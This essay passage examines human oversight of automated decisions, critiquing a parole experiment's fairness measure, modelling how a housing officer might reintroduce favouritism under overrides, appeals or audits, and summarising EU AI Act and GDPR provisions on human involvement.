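An office might try to keep its overseers fair by showing them where bias is likely. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 Americans, none recruited for legal expertise, decided whether to grant parole. The researchers built the candidates' profiles from real arrest records and gave each race and sex the same criminal histories, so a fair decision maker would tend to deny parole to each group equally often.

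Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and against whom. The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were right half the time, and the charts were randomly generated.

The researchers measured the gap between each participant's parole denial rates for the two groups. The last row of the table shows the average gap for someone who ignores race and sex and decides by tossing a coin.

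| Average gap in denial rates (percentage points) | Alone, 8 decisions | With AI, 16 decisions | With AI and bias chart, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between races | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Between sexes | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Coin tosses | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than unaided ones. But the measure ignores which group did worse, so random differences never cancel out. With four candidates of each race, denying parole to three of one and one of the other already makes a gap of 50 points. For *n* candidates in each group, the average gap from coin tosses is:

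C(2*n*, *n*) / 4ⁿ

Here C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. The gap shrinks as *n* grows, even if nobody becomes fairer. Daish and colleagues simulated the effect of the unequal numbers beforehand and judged it non-significant. But the racial gaps they measured are almost exactly what chance would produce, so the experiment is little evidence that the charts reduced racial bias, or that participants had much of it to begin with.

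A repeat with the same number of decisions in each part would be a fairer test. It could also include a warning to participants about their own bias. The charts described the AI's bias, but an office with an impartial lottery would need to show the officer a record of his own overrides.

### Four forms of oversight in the housing office

Suppose the office runs the lottery but keeps the officer on, and he still wants A to have eight flats. How close he can get to that number depends on what the office lets him change. The figures below are calculated from simple assumptions and are not experimental results.

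If he can override any result, he can restore his old split in full by replacing just two of B's winners with two A households. He would still agree with the system in eight cases out of ten, more often than the judges who followed recommendations 70% of the time. An office that took his high rate of agreement as a sign of impartiality would miss the favouritism.

Requiring a written reason for each override might not stop the officer. Suppose a quarter of the households in each group have a circumstance that could justify an exception, such as an illness or a relative who needs care. After a typical draw, 54 households in A have no flat, and about 13 of them have a usable reason. The officer picks two of these. Both reasons are true, but he never looks for the nine households in B that have equally good ones.

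The paperwork helps only if someone compares the households he chose with those he passed over. A log of the overrides would also expose him quickly. If an impartial overseer's exceptions fell on households at random, about 24% of them (0.4 × 0.6) would take a flat from B and give it to A. The chance of three such overrides in a row is 1.4%. An auditor using the log could therefore notice the pattern by the second round, but would need four or five rounds to notice it by counting flats.

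The office could instead take the officer out of individual cases and let households appeal to a second reviewer who can't see their group. If it draws eight flats by lot and holds back two for successful appeals, A can expect 4.8 of the eight. If 18 households in A and six in B appeal with equally strong cases, A would win 1.5 of the remaining two on average, for a total of 6.3. A gains slightly, even though the reviewer is impartial, because its households appeal more often. A reviewer who secretly gave both flats to A could raise its total only to 6.8, because the fixed number of flats held back limits how much appeals can change the result.

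The office could reduce the difference in appeal rates by helping people to appeal. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that, to challenge public AI decisions, people wanted help understanding the decision, support with the challenge itself, and clarity about who was responsible.

Hiding a household's group also takes more than deleting a label, because the review becomes less blind as the reviewer gets more context. For example, a household may write that it needs one of the new flats because a disabled grandfather lives beside them, but this also reveals which end of town the household comes from. An assistant could change "near the church on Mill Road" to "within walking distance", but somebody has to see the original to do that.

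Finally, people could audit the rule and leave individual results alone. An auditor would check the software, compare each group's results over several rounds, and recommend changes that apply to everyone. The officer would then have no way to move a flat to a particular household, although A could still lobby for a rule that suits it, such as priority for long-term residents. The audit also wouldn't help a household this year if the rule didn't cover its needs.

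| Form of oversight | Flats A can expect | When it can help a household with unusual needs | How favouritism can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override in any case | 8 | Immediately | The officer swaps winners |
| Override with written reasons | 8, unless someone compares cases | Immediately | The officer notices only A's reasons |
| Appeal to a reviewer who can't see the group | 6.3 | In the same round | A appeals more often, or details reveal the group |
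| Audit of the rule | 6 | From the next round | A lobbies for a rule that favours it |

An office could combine the last two forms, using appeals for unusual cases and an audit to check both the lottery and the appeals. This wouldn't satisfy people in A who want the officer back as their advocate. But in Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment, participants saw the process as fairer when the bank allowed appeals, but not when an employee checked decisions. If households react the same way, the office can gain the acceptance that human involvement can bring without giving the officer full discretion.

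### What European law requires

Two European Union laws deal with human involvement in such decisions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used for hiring, education, credit and public assistance, which under the Act's preamble includes help with housing. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing a result. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

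Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the regulation to 24 July 2026, and it came into force three days later. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties are postponed until 2028.

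Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Since this right depends on the same high-risk list, it is unclear how much people can use it before December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.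 A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to make automated decisions under contracts easier to justify.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. Having an officer sign whatever the system produces may therefore not take a decision outside Article 22. This pushes offices to give officers real power to change results.

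The AI Act probably doesn't cover a simple housing lottery, because it applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 has no such limit, so a lottery that allocates flats without human involvement would probably need one of its exceptions.

Neither law deals directly with favouritism by the overseer. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but not the tendency to overrule it to favour one's own group. Article 22 guarantees access to a human without requiring anyone to check whom that human helps. Discrimination law still applies to the officer's overrides, but B's households would need evidence of a pattern to use it. The right to an explanation may not provide that evidence, because an officer who discards the system's result and gives a B household's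 flat to someone in A can argue that he didn't base his decision on the system.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending regulation extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may help auditors, who can't compare results for two religions without knowing which households belong to each. But the provision is aimed at bias in AI systems, so an office that wanted to study its own staff's overrides might need another legal basis.

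An office can still go further than these laws require. Under the GDPR, someone with the authority to change a decision must be able to reconsider it, but Article 22 does not require this person to know the household's group or to be the officer who used to let the flats.
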